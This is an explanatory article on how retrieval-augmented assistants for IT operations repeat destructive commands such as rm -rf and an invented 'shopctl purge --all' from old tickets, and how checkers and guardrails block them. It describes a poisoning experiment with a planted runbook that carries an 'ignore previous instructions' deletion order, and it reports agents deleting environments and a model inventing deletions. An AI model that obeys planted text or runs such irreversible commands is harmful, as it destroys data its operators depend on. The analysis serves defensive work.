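# Destructive commands copied from retrieved records: how language models repeat them and how checkers block them

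## How a command in an old record reaches an operator or a shell

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to a language model's prompt before the model answers. Engineers who keep computer systems running use it to search their own working records: incident tickets (the history of a single fault), runbooks (the steps for a known task) and postmortems (reports that teams write after an outage). *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Microsoft alone maintain more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides, which more than 60,000 people use every month.

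Operational records contain many commands, including some that delete data or shut down systems. Such a command may have been right when an engineer typed it, but a model that answers from the record years later can repeat it to someone whose machine is different.

### The old ticket

In an invented example, a test machine at an online shop ran out of disk space two years ago, and the order service on it stopped. The engineer on duty removed a directory of exported orders with `rm -rf`, the Unix command that deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. She then reset the database with `shopctl purge --all`, a company command that empties every table. The service came back and she closed the ticket. She lost nothing of value, because the orders on the machine were made up.

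Today a live machine raises an alert with almost the same wording as the earlier one. The engineer now on duty has never used `shopctl purge` and asks the company's assistant what fixed the problem last time. Four texts in the company's records are relevant to his question.

| Where it stands | What it contains | Wording shared with the new alert |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket, header | Host: orders-test-03. Environment: test. | Very little |
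| Ticket, main entry | Disk full, order service failing. Removed /data/exports with `rm -rf`, then ran `shopctl purge --all`. Service back. | Nearly all of it |
| Ticket, last comment | Never run purge on a live host. It empties every table and there is no undo. | None |
| Separate ticket, three weeks later | Real cause on test-03 was log rotation. The purge was a mistake and fixed nothing. | Very little |

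Long before the alert, the assistant's software cut every document into passages called chunks. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) gives two reasons for doing this. A single numerical representation of a long document blurs its details into its dominant themes, so a search for one specific fact tends to fail. Whole documents also make poor prompts, because models often miss information far from the beginning or end of a long text. Splitting improves retrieval, but it also separates statements that depend on each other. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) notes that fragmentation removes context a reader needs to interpret a passage correctly. In the shop's ticket, the header, the main entry and the last comment each became a separate chunk.

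Next, a second model (an embedding model) turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The index stores these. When the engineer asks his question, the system computes a vector for it too and ranks the stored passages by closeness, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

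Here *q* is the vector of the question and *p* that of a passage. The system keeps the few passages with the highest scores. The score contains no term for the age of the passage, the kind of machine it describes, or whether the fix worked. The ticket's main entry therefore scores highest, while the system may leave out the warning, which mentions neither a disk nor an order service. If the system keeps twenty passages instead of three, it is more likely to include the warning, but among much more text.

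One partial fix for this problem is contextual retrieval, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how a language model writes a note on each passage's role in its document, typically 50 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and the system attaches the note to the passage before indexing. Engineering teams report gains of 5 to 15% in retrieval precision. For the shop, a note that the entry concerns a test host would restore one of the missing facts. The later ticket would still be missing, because the method adds context only from the passage's own document and cannot connect facts that different people recorded in separate documents.

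Another fix, late chunking, runs the whole document through the embedding model before splitting it into passages, so that each passage's vector reflects some of the surrounding text. *Reconstructing Context* (2025) compares the two methods. Late chunking changes which passages the search finds, but the prompt still receives only the passage's own text.

A correction can also disappear before the text is split. The system of Unnikrishnan and colleagues, which writes troubleshooting guides from past incidents, first cleans the discussion threads, partly by dropping comments of fewer than 25 characters as uninformative. This rule would drop the comment "wrong fix, do not reuse", which has 23. Whether the system has ever lost such a comment is unknown, but engineers tend to write corrections briefly, so length is a poor basis for dropping comments.

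The assistant now assembles its prompt from its standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the engineer's question. Those passages can change the answer a good deal. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) gives an example with a software vulnerability that became public after the model's training data ended. From the system logs alone, the model proposes isolating the host. With retrieved text on that vulnerability in the prompt, it proposes mitigations specific to the flaw. Retrieval improves the answer in this example, which doesn't measure how often such changes occur. In the shop's case, the same influence produces something like "A similar incident was resolved by removing /data/exports and running `shopctl purge --all`." This is a nearly accurate account of the old incident, but repeating those steps on the live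 machine would empty the order database.

### Destructive commands and the meaning of "leak"

A destructive command is a shell, database or infrastructure command that deletes, overwrites or stops something and is hard or impossible to reverse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a coding model, lists examples including `rm -rf` and `git reset --hard`, which throws away uncommitted changes to code. OpenAI also points out that a request as mild as "clean the folder" can mask a destructive command. Mild wording in old tickets can do the same: an engineer who writes that she "cleared some space" may have deleted a year of exports. The purge command is destructive on both the test host and the live one, even though nobody needed the test data.

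Command copying occurs when a model's answer repeats a command from the retrieved text, either word for word or with only its arguments changed. Replacing the old directory with the matching one on the live machine still counts as copying, but composing a delete command that appears in no retrieved passage does not. This distinction matters when interpreting the evidence because most tests of dangerous commands examine ones that models compose themselves.

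An unsafe command has leaked when it passes in this way from the record into the answer. In security writing, a leak usually means the disclosure of secrets, as in the "secret-leak rate", one of the tests that *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes for assistants in network and IT operations. In the shop's case, no secret is disclosed, because the engineer is entitled to read the ticket. The danger is that he might act on it.

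The model does not invent the leaked command either. A grounding check, which tests whether the content of an answer appears in the retrieved text, would pass the shop's answer. Unnikrishnan and colleagues even require every command to match an engineer's comment character by character. This rule prevents made-up commands but does not ensure that a genuine one is safe to run again. Genuine instructions can also be wrong. In an internal Microsoft study that the same paper cites, incorrect instructions accounted for 11.21% of complaints about troubleshooting guides. Bilal and colleagues class tickets and runbooks as advisory, below authoritative sources such as signed configuration baselines, and list stale steps and unclear intent as common faults in tickets and runbooks. They add that using stale instructions to change a running system can be worse than having none.

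### Advice to a person, or a command the agent runs

Whether a command in an assistant's answer goes to an operator or straight to a shell depends on the assistant's tools. Bilal and colleagues divide these into tools that read evidence, propose a change or execute one. An assistant with no execution tools can only give advice, and a person has to type the command. Even one execution tool lets the software run a command itself, which makes it an agent. Of the 13 operational systems in their survey, eight only read and diagnose. The other five can propose changes or carry them out within limits, and four of those five have run something, in an operational case or a test environment. None of the 13 evaluations covers the full chain of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback.

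A human who reads a tool's advice may not catch its errors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that four severe incidents hit Amazon's retail website in a single week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. Amazon replied publicly that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. The extent of the AI involvement is disputed. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw an internal document that at first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but the reference was deleted before the meeting where Amazon planned to use the document.

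Even Amazon's own account describes a real case like the shop's ticket, in which a person acted on a confident answer drawn from an old page. The case is weaker as evidence of command copying, because Amazon does not mention a destructive command and "inferred" could mean that the tool did not repeat anything verbatim.

In contrast, some agents run commands themselves. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let its coding agent Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025, and that a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system followed. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon rejects this characterisation, calling the involvement of AI a coincidence and saying that any developer tool or manual action could cause the same issue. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* adds, from the same employees' accounts, that the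 AI tools in this and an earlier outage had operator-level permissions, and that the engineers did not get a second person's approval before finalising the changes. Neither report traces the deletion to a retrieved record, so the case belongs with commands that agents devise themselves.

### Accidental copying and planted text

An attacker can use the same path on purpose. Bilal and colleagues describe attackers slipping corrupted runbook passages and fake "known fix" documents into the store so that the assistant will propose a harmful change. Security researchers call this poisoning.

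The subject here is the accident, in which an honest engineer wrote down what she did. Accidents and deliberate poisoning work in partly similar ways, so experiments on poisoning can show how readily a model repeats what it retrieves. Their defences have less in common. Bilal and colleagues recommend protecting against planted documents with provenance records, signed or reviewed documents, and retrieval filters by owner and freshness. A signature would not help with the shop's ticket, because a real employee wrote it, nobody altered the text, and the service did come back after she ran the command. A freshness filter might well remove a two-year-old entry, and a reviewer who knew about the later ticket certainly could.

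### Four places for a check

The first opportunity to catch the command comes before the ticket is indexed. A reviewer can read the whole ticket, including the header and last comment, and either mark the purge as suitable for test hosts only or keep the entry out of the store. However, the reviewer cannot see the future alert for which the ticket may be retrieved.

After retrieval, software can compare the alert with the retrieved passage. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a library for placing controls around language models, includes "retrieval rails" that can reject or alter a passage before it reaches the prompt. A rule at this point could discard passages from test machines whenever the alert comes from a live machine, provided the passage is still labeled with its host.

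The third place is the answer itself, where an output rail in the same library can block or edit text before the user reads it. If the assistant only advises, its software can't intervene after that, because the engineer pastes the command into his own terminal.

A company can check a command before execution if an agent runs it, or if the company also guards its engineers' terminals. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes execution rails that validate a tool call and its arguments, and *CARE* (2026) is a research system that evaluates an agent's shell commands before they run. A check at this point can consider the exact command and the machine it would affect. NVIDIA lists input rails, which screen the user's question, and output rails as the most common kinds. An input rail would let through a question about a full disk because the question itself is harmless.

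Programs at the last two places are checkers. A checker is separate from the generating model and allows, flags or blocks a proposed command before anyone sees it or anything runs it. Many checkers use a blocklist or an allowlist. A blocklist contains patterns for forbidden commands, and any command that matches none of them passes. With an allowlist, the checker accepts only the listed commands and refuses everything else or sends it to a person for review. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes the same choice for shell syntax. New syntax runs by default if the checker uses a list of unsafe forms. If it uses a small grammar of approved forms, new syntax triggers a request for approval, so people have to answer more requests.

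A typical blocklist contains `rm -rf`, so the checker blocks the first half of the shop's old fix. It blocks `shopctl purge --all`, a non-standard command, only if someone at the company has added a pattern for it. Otherwise the checker lets the destructive command through, an error called a miss. An allowlist would block the purge even if nobody had foreseen it. It would also block a harmless `shopctl status` that nobody had listed, which is a false alarm, and the engineer with the full disk would have to wait for someone to approve it.

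## Assistants designed to copy commands from past records

The shop's assistant repeated the purge command by accident, but several published systems copy commands by design. The strictest is FixItFlow, the guide-writing system of Unnikrishnan and colleagues, which requires every command to match an engineer's comment exactly. Descriptions of these systems are good evidence of what designers ask for, but they don't report how often the commands are destructive, because none of the designers counted.

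### Why designers prefer copied commands

Language models make mistakes when they write long commands themselves. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 92 troubleshooting guides from nine teams at Microsoft. The guides contained 405 templates for searching service logs, which averaged 26.6 lines and were as long as 109. An engineer normally copies the template, fills in details from the incident report and runs it. When models had to produce the finished query, they sometimes ignored the template and wrote their own version, left out conditions or made syntax errors. StepFly therefore extracts the templates in advance, so that during an incident the software only has to fill in the details. With the model GPT-4.1, the whole system succeeded in about 94% of its tests on real guides and incidents.

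Those queries only read logs, so a faulty one wastes time or misleads the engineer, but a faulty deletion is much worse. If a model rewrites a command that deletes test orders from a database and drops the condition that limits it to those orders, the new command deletes the real orders too. An exact copy would have kept the condition. Copying can be safer than letting the model write a command from scratch if the original command suits the machine.

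### From incident thread to guide

FixItFlow takes in resolved incidents that have at least six comments from engineers. For each one, it collects the discussion, any summary of the fix, and background data such as severity and time. It then removes formatting, automated messages and very short comments, and merges duplicate incidents. Together, these steps cut the volume of text by 35 to 40%. Merging could help the online shop if the software identified the later ticket about log rotation as related, because it would join the two threads and keep the correction with the command.

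Next, a language model summarises each incident under 13 headings, including the exact commands, the temporary and permanent fixes, and how engineers confirmed that a fix worked. The purge would pass as a confirmed fix, since the service did come back. If the text exceeds the model's limit of 100,000 tokens, the system takes the shortest comments first to cover as many incidents as possible. It therefore drops the longest comments first, and these may well include an engineer's explanation of why a fix was a mistake.

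Finally, the system groups similar incidents and writes a guide with sections on symptoms, diagnosis and mitigation. This can turn a command that one engineer typed once, on one machine, into a step in the procedure for a whole class of incidents.

### Grounding checks and safety checks

Under the copying rule, the model may not paraphrase a command, complete a partial one or work one out from a description. If an engineer wrote only that she restarted the service, the guide has to report the restart and note that she gave no command. Unnikrishnan and colleagues enforce the rule with a checklist in the prompt, which the model must go through before it includes an incident. They don't report how often the model complied, although they could have checked every command with a plain text search of the comments.

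Unnikrishnan and colleagues write that the rule eliminates fabricated instructions and ensures "operational safety". If the model complies every time, it will not fabricate commands, but it does not follow that the commands are safe. A safety check has to compare the command with the machine where it will run, including what data the machine holds and whether a backup exists. A grounding check compares the command only with the record, so it gives the same result for the shop's purge on a test machine and a live one.

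The rule also preserves a destructive command's old arguments, so a guide that includes the shop's `rm -rf` command targets the directory that was full two years ago. And it stops the model from making the command safer. A cautious engineer might list the files first or delete only those older than 90 days, but the model can't include either precaution unless someone took it in the original thread.

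Unnikrishnan and colleagues describe no filter for destructive commands at any stage. The closest thing is an instruction that the mitigation section should cover the coordination of risks, verification and prevention. A model could respond by printing a warning beside the purge, but only if an engineer had written one, because the prompt also limits the model to what engineers explicitly mentioned. In the shop's case, someone had written a warning in the last comment. Unlike a search that returns isolated passages, FixItFlow works from the whole discussion, so that warning would probably reach the model with the command.

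### Engineers' ratings of the guides

Unnikrishnan and colleagues sent a survey to on-call engineers, and 26 completed it. A positive rating means one of the top two points on the scale.

| Question about the generated guide | Answers | Mean | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it easy to read and follow? | 26 | 3.46 | 61.5% |
| Do the steps follow logically? | 26 | 3.08 | 42.3% |
| Are the problem, causes and mitigation steps correct? | 26 | 2.92 | 42.3% |
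| Does it contain everything needed? | 26 | 2.62 | 23.1% |
| Are you satisfied with it overall? | 26 | 2.58 | 19.2% |
| Would you adopt it, with minor edits? | 13 | 0.23 | 0.0% |

Only 11 of the 26 engineers rated factual accuracy positively. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 25.5% to 61.1%. The question covered causes and mitigation steps together, so some engineers may have given low ratings because the diagnosis was wrong, even where every command was genuine. None of the questions covered whether the steps were safe to run again.

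The finding that none of the 13 engineers who answered would adopt the guide may be an artefact of the calculation. The reported 0.0% is the share of answers in the top two points of a five-point scale, but the mean answer was 0.23, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. Three "yes" answers out of 13 would give that mean if the survey recorded yes as 1 and no as 0, and in that case no answer could have reached the top two points. Unnikrishnan and colleagues also report a net promoter score (the share of people who would recommend a product minus the share who would not) of −100, the lowest possible value. It is unclear how they arrived at this score, because none of the six questions they list is about recommending the guide.

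The FixItFlow paper says its guides are better than those GPT-4o writes without the special prompts and data cleaning, but gives no scores for GPT-4o. In a follow-up interview, one engineer found the guide useful but doubted teams would adopt it. Another complained that mitigation steps were missing.

The abstract also mentions a 2.3-fold reduction in mitigation time, in a sentence about the generated guides, but that figure compares incidents that had a linked guide with incidents that had none. The paper describes no trial in which engineers resolved incidents using guides that FixItFlow had written. Even for existing guides, the comparison can't show that the guides caused the reduction, because teams tend to write guides for recurring problems, which may be quicker to fix anyway because they are familiar. Shetty, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *AutoTSG*, found a smaller difference at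 Microsoft, where serious incidents took about 19 hours to mitigate without a guide and about 13 with one, a ratio of roughly 1.5.

### Wrong and outdated instructions

The figures that Unnikrishnan and colleagues cite on faults in existing guides, including 11.21% for incorrect instructions, come from the same study by Shetty and colleagues, who collected 428 pieces of feedback on 394 guides over four months and sorted each by its main point. Missing information was the most common complaint, at 32.24%, followed by broken links at 13.32%. The 11.21% represents 48 comments about incorrect or misleading content, which includes conflicting steps as well as faulty commands. Another 28 comments (6.54%) were about outdated content. These percentages are shares of the feedback, not of the guides. Engineers mostly comment when something has annoyed them, and 367 of the 428 comments came with a thumbs-down.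 Shetty and colleagues did not count how many of the faulty commands could have been destructive.

A command in an outdated record can become dangerous even though its text stays the same. Two years ago, the shop's /data/exports directory held copies of made-up orders. If another team now keeps its only copy of the tax records there, the old `rm -rf` would delete them. Checking that the command exactly matches the old ticket won't catch this, because the ticket has not changed. Amazon updated its internal guidance after its incident with the outdated wiki.

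A command's age is only a rough guide to its danger, though. The purge was unsafe for live machines on the day the engineer typed it, and a harmless command that checks free disk space may stay useful for decades.

### Two assistants for supercomputer users

In *Before the Ticket*, Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026) describe an assistant for researchers who use Purdue University's supercomputers. It draws on the centre's user guides and 15,268 support tickets from 2023 onwards. They left out 19,714 older tickets because much of that collection concerned retired hardware and documentation that no longer exists.

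A language model turned the ticket threads into question-and-answer pairs. It was told to keep commands and file paths verbatim and to write each resolution as a direct instruction. For the shop's ticket, that would turn a report of one event, "I ran the purge and the service came back", into the advice "Run the purge".

Barezi and colleagues cleaned the data thoroughly for other purposes. They dropped 1,153 unresolved tickets and masked 4,557 pieces of personal data that an earlier pass had missed. They also had the model rewrite replies in which staff had done something for the user, such as raising a storage quota, to explain how to request the change instead. They searched for phrases like "has been added" to catch replies that still claimed an action or reported a temporary outage. The first list missed about 3% of these replies because staff had worded them differently. A longer list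 caught more of them but also caught some useful answers.

They call their largest quality risk "faithful reproduction of the wrong thing". For example, an assistant might claim to have raised someone's quota because a staff member once did so for another user. Repeating a destructive command would be a similar failure with a worse result, but they describe no screening for such commands.

Barezi and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on 11,244 of the question-and-answer pairs. The assistant answers from what it learned in training, without searching the tickets. If it repeats a dangerous command, the command comes from its training, not from retrieved text. Such an error is also harder to correct, because an operator would have to retrain the model rather than just remove a bad ticket from a search index.

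They did test a version that retrieves the five most similar tickets and passes their resolutions to a model told to preserve technical terms verbatim. On 400 questions not used in training, two other language models scored its correctness at an average of 2.86 out of 5, against 3.20 for the trained model. The difference was clear in only one model's scores. More relevant here, the retrieval version combined fixes from similar but different tickets into long answers, with more steps that did not apply to the user's problem. In the shop's case, the purge would be one of those steps.

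These scores would not show whether an answer was dangerous. The judges compared each answer with what staff had told the user and had instructions to mark down invented commands. A destructive command that staff had recommended would count as correct.

The Purdue design has some protection against old or misplaced commands. When the assistant searches the user guides, it ranks pages about other clusters (groups of linked computers) below the rest. If the guides and the ticket-trained model differ on a command, the combined answer should follow the guides, which the centre keeps current. However, the combined answers scored only 2.66 for correctness, and Barezi and colleagues now consider it safer to return the ticket-trained model's answer and the guide-based answer side by side. They also propose checking the commands in an answer against the cluster the user asked about, but they have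 not built this check yet.

*FRAGATA* (Paramés-Estévez, Filloy-Montesino et al., 2026) describes a system for searching about twenty years of support tickets, which record conversations between staff and users at the Galicia Supercomputing Center in Spain. Before indexing, the software removes e-mail headers, signatures and the quoted text of earlier messages, so that each piece of information appears once. This makes searching more precise, but it can separate a warning from its subject. If someone replies "never run this on the new storage" above a quoted command, the cleaned reply no longer shows which command the warning was about.

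Paramés-Estévez and colleagues mention no age limit and no screening of commands, though staff can restrict a search by date. In informal tests on real questions from the support team, the system found old tickets that the centre's previous search had missed. They built the system to find such tickets, but this also makes forgotten commands easier to find.

FRAGATA currently has a safeguard that the other systems lack. It returns short excerpts with links to the original tickets instead of generating an answer, so experienced staff can open the whole ticket and read the date and the last comment. Paramés-Estévez and colleagues plan to add a conversational interface that combines past tickets into "actionable answers". Readers would then see the model's account first and have to follow a link to find the surrounding discussion.

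| | FixItFlow | Purdue assistant | FRAGATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records used | Resolved incidents with six or more engineer comments | Tickets from 2023 on; current user guides | About 20 years of tickets; technical documentation |
| Removed | Formatting, automated and very short comments, duplicates | Older tickets, unresolved cases, personal data, claims of staff actions | E-mail headers, signatures, quoted messages |
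| Treatment of commands | Exact copy from a comment | Verbatim in the training data | Part of the searchable ticket text |
| Output | Troubleshooting guide | Generated answer | Ticket links and excerpts |
| Screening for destructive commands | None described | None described | None described |

### Commercial tools that reuse earlier fixes

Cloud companies now sell or deploy assistants built on the same idea. *Introducing TSGen* (Genkin, 2026) describes another Microsoft system, which writes guides from past incidents and updates them as new incidents occur to keep the documentation from going stale. By April 2026, teams had accepted and published dozens of its guides for real on-call use. TSGen writes guides for both engineers and AI agents, so a copied command may reach software that can run it without anyone reading the guide first.

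Microsoft says that its Azure SRE Agent, an assistant for people who keep cloud services running, can identify "previously successful resolution steps" and reuse them in similar incidents. The shop's purge would look like such a step because the service recovered after it. According to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*, the agent's answers are "grounded" and include links to the sources. A link helps if an engineer opens it and reads the ticket to the end. Users can also ask the agent to save the steps of a finished investigation as a guide, which Microsoft says the agent will find and follow automatically the next time. The agent could then repeat a mistake from the first investigation without anyone searching for the old incident.

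Some designs require human review or a test before an old record is reused. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), a model proposes additions to runbooks from the commands that operators used in tickets, and people review the proposals. AWS's *Learned Skills* describes an agent that draws lessons from its own investigations, mainly about how to use its tools efficiently. Where the agent has access to the live infrastructure, it tests these lessons there and discards any that prove false. This is a sensible defence against outdated records, but it doesn't test whether acting on a lesson would do harm. For example, a similar test at the shop would confirm that `shopctl` is still installed on the live machine and that `purge --all` still empties every table.

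## Experiments on models repeating unsafe retrieved text

Designers often want an assistant to repeat commands from old records exactly, but only an experiment can show how often a model repeats a destructive one. The ideal experiment would ask an assistant the same operations questions three times: without retrieved text, with passages from old tickets, and with those passages plus a checker on the answers. Researchers would then count the destructive commands in each set of answers. No such experiment appears to have been published. The closest published experiments study a planted runbook, scripts in real support tickets, harmful questions, misleading documents, and procedures that agents save for later use.

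### Copy rate and pass-through rate

Two rates would describe the outcome of such an experiment. The copy rate is the share of answers that repeat a destructive command, out of those for which the search returned one. The pass-through rate is the share of those repeats that the checker lets through.

$$c=\frac{\text{answers that repeat the command}}{\text{answers with a destructive command in the retrieved text}}\qquad t=\frac{\text{repeats that pass the checker}}{\text{answers that repeat the command}}$$

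Suppose the online shop tests its assistant on 200 questions, and each time the search returns a ticket with a destructive command. If 60 answers repeat the command, the copy rate is 30%. If the checker blocks 45 of those 60 answers and lets 15 through, the pass-through rate is 25%. A destructive command then reaches the engineer in 15 of the 200 answers, or 7.5%, which is the product of the two rates.

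A model that copies destructive commands 75% of the time, behind a checker that misses 10% of them, lets through the same 7.5% as a model that copies them 7.5% of the time with no checker. But the first setup depends almost entirely on the checker's list of patterns, so a new in-house command that nobody has listed would reach engineers in three answers out of four.

A model can write `rm -rf` from general knowledge, so the answers without retrieval serve as a baseline, and only the increase over it is due to the tickets. For `shopctl purge --all` the baseline should be close to zero, since a model that has never seen the shop's internal tools is very unlikely to produce the command. Researchers would also have to count warnings separately, because the answer "never run `shopctl purge --all` on a live host" contains the command but advises against it.

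Tests of checkers usually start from a list of commands and involve no retrieval. For example, the judge prompts that *CARE* uses for comparison contain the command to be judged but no ticket.

### A planted runbook

In *TriFleetRCA*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) ran the experiment closest to the shop's situation. They built an assistant that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a system for running applications across a cluster of machines. They deliberately caused four kinds of fault, such as an application exceeding its memory limit, and asked the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for the root cause and a runbook step. One of the runbooks contained an instruction for the model to delete the namespace, the division of the cluster that holds the application.

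The researchers ran each fault five times under five configurations, which gave 100 analyses. In 80 of them, a guard compared every runbook with a short list of patterns typical of planted instructions before the text could enter the prompt. It rejected the planted runbook all 80 times, which was inevitable after the first rejection because the guard always gives the same result for the same text. The researchers switched the guard off for the other 20. The planted runbook entered the prompt every time, but the model never recommended the deletion.

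The copy rate was 0 out of 20, and Patel and colleagues conclude that the guard prevented nothing in this setting. The experiment can't give a pass-through rate, because there were no repeats to check and the guard inspects documents instead of answers.

With only twenty analyses, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 16% (by Wilson's method, which the paper uses for its accuracy figures). Even this range assumes that the analyses are independent, although they repeat four faults with one model and one runbook. The runbook was also easy to distrust, because it included an instruction to ignore previous instructions and the deletion did not fit the evidence from the cluster. The shop's old ticket, written in good faith about a nearly identical alert, has neither flaw. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their guard would pass a runbook that presented the deletion as standard practice,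 and that their result is little evidence about other attacks or models.

An early version of the software did not always collect the record of why an application had stopped. When one application had run out of memory, the model answered only that it kept crashing, with a stated confidence of 0.8. The researchers warn against relying on low confidence to signal missing evidence. An assistant that never received the ticket's header or its last comment could also recommend the purge with high confidence.

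### Scripts from real tickets

Copying looks much more common in *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026), which describes an assistant for the support staff of a Romanian agency that finances rural investments. The assistant searches 15,073 resolved tickets and drafts scripts in SQL, the standard language for querying and changing databases. A technician reviews and runs the scripts.

The software originally split tickets into chunks of 1,024 characters. In 73% of the tickets with executable SQL, this left the script in a different chunk from the description of the problem. Mușetoiu changed the system to replace each retrieved chunk with the whole ticket, then asked it again about 27 tickets whose real fixes included SQL. The answers had contained 46% of the key names in the real fix, such as table and stored procedure names, and after the change they contained 83%. The number of answers with a complete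 transaction structure rose from 19 to 23. A program counted exact matches, so these figures do not depend on a model's judgment.

This is the closest thing to a copy rate from real operational records, but it covers all scripts, not just destructive ones. The test also made copying easy. The questions came from tickets already in the index, and in a larger sample the assistant listed the original ticket among its top three sources 95% of the time. A new fault would match an old ticket less closely. Mușetoiu counts the increase as an improvement because the script in the ticket was the right answer. The same change at the shop would put both the purge and the warning against it into the prompt.

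The assistant also copied arguments, and its early draft scripts sometimes contained the real identifiers of a person from a previous case. After Mușetoiu replaced such values in the tickets with placeholders like `<id>`, the model wrote templates for the technician to fill in, and the system passed 23 of 27 automatic checks, up from 20. During both tests, a configuration error cut off the start of long prompts, including the assistant's rules. Masking could help with the first half of the shop's fix, because the engineer would have to choose a directory for `rm -rf`. It would not help with `shopctl purge --all`, which contains no value to mask.

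When no ticket matched a request, the model adapted a script from a different operation and invented the table name. Mușetoiu then added a prompt rule that allowed script reuse only for the same field or column. In a replay of that incident, the assistant showed the nearest earlier scripts and stated their limits.

Mușetoiu also found that a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) added destructive commands of its own. It summarised groups of similar tickets into 41 playbooks, and 23 of these contained dangerous statements, such as deletions, that appeared in none of the source tickets. Anyone who counted the destructive commands without checking the tickets would have mistaken the invented ones for copies. Mușetoiu discarded the playbooks and had the software copy the SQL from the most typical ticket in each group, while the model wrote only the surrounding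 explanation. Like FixItFlow's verbatim rule, this keeps out invented commands but not deletions that were in the original ticket.

### Harmful questions with and without documents

In the larger experiments on retrieval and safety, a user asks for harmful information. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieved passages. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 9.2% of the time with it.

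Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer to the question. The other sets were safe, but Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with them. These cases made up 81.8% of its unsafe answers, mainly because almost all the sets were safe. The rate of unsafe answers was much higher with unsafe sets, at roughly three in ten when calculated from these figures.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separate the effects of harmful content, a related topic and additional text. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions and supplied the Wikipedia articles directly, so search quality could not affect the results. The table shows the percentage of answers that correctly gave the harmful information. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades on about 95% of a sample of 100.

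| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Every model gave the harmful information about three to six times as often when it was in the documents as when there were no documents. Random documents almost eliminated correct harmful answers, so longer prompts alone do not explain the increase. Documents on the same topic had mixed effects. In a separate harmfulness rating, Qwen's answers were clearly more harmful with same-topic documents than with none, Phi's were slightly more harmful, and the other three models' were about the same or less harmful. These results only partly support the earlier finding that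 safe documents make models less safe.

The second column of figures is the relevant one for the shop, because the ticket contains the purge. It shows that text in the prompt can appear in an answer even when the model has been trained to withhold such information. The percentages don't apply directly to the shop, because the study's harmful questions gave the models a reason to refuse. "What fixed the full disk last time?" gives no such reason, so an assistant might copy more often. Or it might copy less often, if it recognises `rm -rf` and suggests something milder. The models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models, because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of use.

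### Harmless requests with harmful or false text

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examines how models respond when users ask them to perform a harmless task on harmful text. When the prompt included an instruction to check the text for safety first, harmful responses fell below 5% for several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. The paper concludes that many models can recognise harmful material but often complete the task without considering whether the text is harmful.

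These are older models, and the text came from the user, not from a search. The more important difference is that the harm was visible in the text. A model asked to check the shop's ticket has a good chance of noticing `rm -rf`. To judge the purge, it would need to know what an in-house command does and whether the target machine is live, neither of which is in the main entry.

Other experiments use ordinary questions and false documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gave models texts that contradicted what they had learned in training. The models followed the text in most cases on every set of questions except one, which contained openly counterfactual claims that were easier to resist. GPT and Claude models kept their own answers more often than Gemini and the open models did. The psychology questions misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings about a conflict, which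 the paper attributes to the plausibility of the false texts. Most often, a model that followed the text showed no sign of detecting a conflict. Gemini and two open models mentioned conflicts more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user.

A model reading the shop's main entry has even less basis for an objection, because it learned nothing about `shopctl` in training that could contradict the ticket. A conflict arises only if the search also returns the warning or the later ticket about log rotation.

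Even then, the model may not act on the conflict. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) examined conversations in which documents, some of them misleading, accumulate over several turns. Across four model families and more than 50,000 evaluations, models often detected the contradiction but failed to resolve it safely. An assistant at the shop could similarly mention the warning and then recommend the purge anyway. The experiment can't show how often this would happen. Its automated judges agreed poorly, with scores between 0.12 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and the paper calls its result a qualitative diagnosis.

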